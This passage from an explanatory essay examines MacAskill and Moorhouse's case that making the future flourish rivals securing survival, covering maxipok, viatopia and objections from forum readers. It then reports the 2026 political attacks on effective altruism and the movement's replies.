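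A donor can't solve either problem completely, so she needs to know what a small improvement is worth. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1% of the best future's value, while one more point of flourishing adds 0.8%, or eight times as much. The figure of 36 is higher because there are 90 points of flourishing left to gain and only 20 of survival. Survival would be the better choice if the same money could buy more than eight times as many points of it. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce risk by 1 in 100,000. To match that, $1 billion spent on flourishing would have to raise *F* by about 1 in 800,000.

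### Why would a surviving future be so poor?

MacAskill suggests that the future most people imagine as good may be worth less than a tenth of what it could be, which would surprise them. He compares it to Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where food is unlimited and nobody grows old. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries already live there, yet these countries are far from perfect. Our own idea of utopia, in which today's worst problems are gone and everyone has plenty of what they now want, may be just as limited.

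MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures would be among the best, and that later generations probably won't aim for them. A society could be free, rich and peaceful and still lose most of the value it could have had through one moral mistake, for instance in how it treats digital minds. It might never notice the mistake, because everyone with any power would be content.

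The low value of *F* therefore depends on ethics as much as on forecasting. Someone who thinks that value levels off once everybody has an excellent life might put our common-sense utopia at 90% of the best possible future, which would make survival the larger problem. It might be below 1% for someone who adds up happiness across the galaxy. Moorhouse warns in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that expressing value as a percentage of the best future can mislead, because a world worth one hundred-thousandth of the best might still be far better than ours, and the joy in it would be real.

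### The case against maxipok

*Better Futures* conflicts with how people usually apply maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an okay outcome. Suppose a government can either raise the chance of survival from 80% to 81% or raise the value of a surviving future from 10% to 20% of the best future's value. If a future worth 10% of the best counts as okay, maxipok favours the first policy. In MacAskill's model, the first policy raises the expected value of the future from 8% to 8.1%, and the second raises it to 16%.

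A defender of maxipok could appeal to Bostrom's own definitions. One of his four kinds of existential disaster, the shriek, is a future that achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. If a future worth 10% of the best counts as a shriek, maxipok recommends preventing it. But then nearly every future MacAskill expects would be an existential disaster, including many that most people would call wonderful. Wherever one draws the line between disaster and success, maxipok also ignores differences in value among the futures on each side. It works well only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. Beckstead made much the same objection in 2013.

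Defenders of maxipok can argue that survival comes first because the survivors can improve things later, as Ord hoped they would during the long reflection. MacAskill doubts that they will get the chance. If governments and companies soon decide who controls advanced AI, what values it has and who owns other star systems, their decisions may be hard to reverse. Instead of a detailed utopia, he proposes "viatopia", a state of society from which people can guide themselves towards the best futures, whatever these turn out to be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish and people would think carefully before making big decisions. Viatopia is close to Ord's existential security, with more emphasis on how people will choose.

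### Can anyone make the future flourish?

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that flourishing is comparable in priority to survival. The actions he suggests include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, giving AI good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding what legal rights digital minds should have and who should own space. He points out that AI safety and biosecurity looked hopeless a decade ago, before people worked on them. This is a reason to fund some research, but it is weak evidence that the research will succeed, partly because nobody has measured how much work on AI safety has reduced the risk.

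On the forum, one commenter argued that promoting flourishing is more reliably good than promoting survival, since a surviving civilisation might create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Another replied that promoting flourishing reliably is much harder in practice. Giving digital minds legal rights, one of MacAskill's own examples, might protect them from cruelty, but they could soon outnumber people so heavily that humans would lose all control of their society. This commenter thought hardly any project was as robustly good as preventing human extinction. MacAskill accepted that particular projects might misfire, but he agreed with the first commenter about survival. He added that a world in need of rescue from catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly run, perhaps because of a war between great powers, so the future saved is probably worse than average. If it were worth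 5% of the best future instead of 10%, preventing extinction would do half as much good as the simple model implies.

He also argues that flourishing is more neglected. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying and would pay a good deal for safety, whereas few people worry about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. He reasons that if existential risk is high, some major failure of rationality must be preventing people from acting in their own interests. A commenter found such a failure unsurprising, since people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone. Neglectedness depends on actual spending, which willingness to pay predicts poorly.

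Another reader compared Moorhouse's target to a small island that a ship will probably miss, and suggested improving the ship instead, so that society keeps getting better even if it never reaches the best place. This objection is strong against aiming for a particular utopia but weaker against viatopia, which is mostly a plan for improving the ship. The reader's approach and viatopia could still divide a budget differently, because a reform that makes the next century much better for everyone might not raise the chance of a near-perfect future.

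A further difficulty is that good values, unlike extinction, last only if every later generation keeps them. Tarsney and Schwitzgebel both gave reasons to doubt that such effects last. The argument in *Better Futures* depends on advanced AI changing this by enforcing today's decisions for a very long time. If AI can do that, the next few decades matter enormously, but so does the danger that somebody will use it to make a mistake permanent.

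Forethought's work overlaps with the work on AI risk, since both concentrate on the same technology in the same few years. Moorhouse thinks that longtermism is "rarely a crux" in choosing among Forethought's subjects, because those subjects could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is plausible for an AI-assisted coup, but less so for the gap between an ordinary utopia and the best feasible future, since someone who cared only about people now alive would be delighted with the ordinary utopia.

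The two goals may also require different timing. A reader argued that governments should pause AI development immediately, to give people time to improve its moral reasoning before making lasting decisions. Moorhouse tentatively preferred an international pause in about two years, when AI could help with the thinking. He guessed that the later pause might be ten times as useful, though he would still welcome one now. The two-year wait would be harder to accept for someone who mainly feared that the next system might kill everyone.

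### The political dispute of 2026

In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the thinking behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Donald Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. The administration argued that the movement's view of AI would make the United States fall behind China, Scribner reports. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards.

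Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described a memo circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. The memo also listed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as one of the people who built the movement's network, although Amodei has insisted that he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic.

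The memo's hostile description of effective altruists is partly true, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Effective altruists do value a foreigner's life as much as a compatriot's, and much of their money goes to poor countries. The charge about future people fits strong longtermists better than it fits the effective altruists surveyed in 2024, most of whom preferred to relieve present suffering.

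A leader in The Economist that October, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, was more favourable, calling the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It praised effective altruists for their charity, respect for evidence and repeated success in predicting rapid progress in AI. It objected that nobody can weigh the interests of trillions of future people, that crude arithmetic makes even a small chance of extinction outweigh people alive today, and that such calculations overlook the dignity of individuals.

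The Economist's leader also held that an argument with intolerable conclusions must contain a hidden mistake. That rule is hard to apply, because Beckstead and Thomas had shown that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has some consequence that seems intolerable. The Economist's practical worry is more serious. A small group of people who control AI could pursue one wrong goal with great power, as effective altruists fear a machine would. MacAskill shares some of this concern, since he includes the concentration of power in human hands among the dangers that *Better Futures* should address.

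The movement has no official leader, so several people responded on its behalf. Robinson told AFP that effective altruists' ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Singer pointed to the lives saved by GiveWell's donors and wrote that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, though such people may well be friendlier to it than the rest of the public. On the movement's forum, a contributor to *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* used visits to Wikipedia's page on effective altruism to measure the crisis and found it much smaller than the FTX crisis. Another contributor doubted that the administration's supporters would look up the movement before deciding they disliked it.

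The attacks could still affect what the movement's money achieves. In an Ipsos poll published in March 2026 and cited by Singer, 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down, which suggests broad support for at least some of what AI safety groups want. Singer fears that Trump is making the subject partisan, as he did with climate change, and so making international cooperation impossible. If that happens, AI policy work will become less tractable, and a donor using the movement's method would have to lower her estimate of what another dollar can do there, however large she thinks the risk is.
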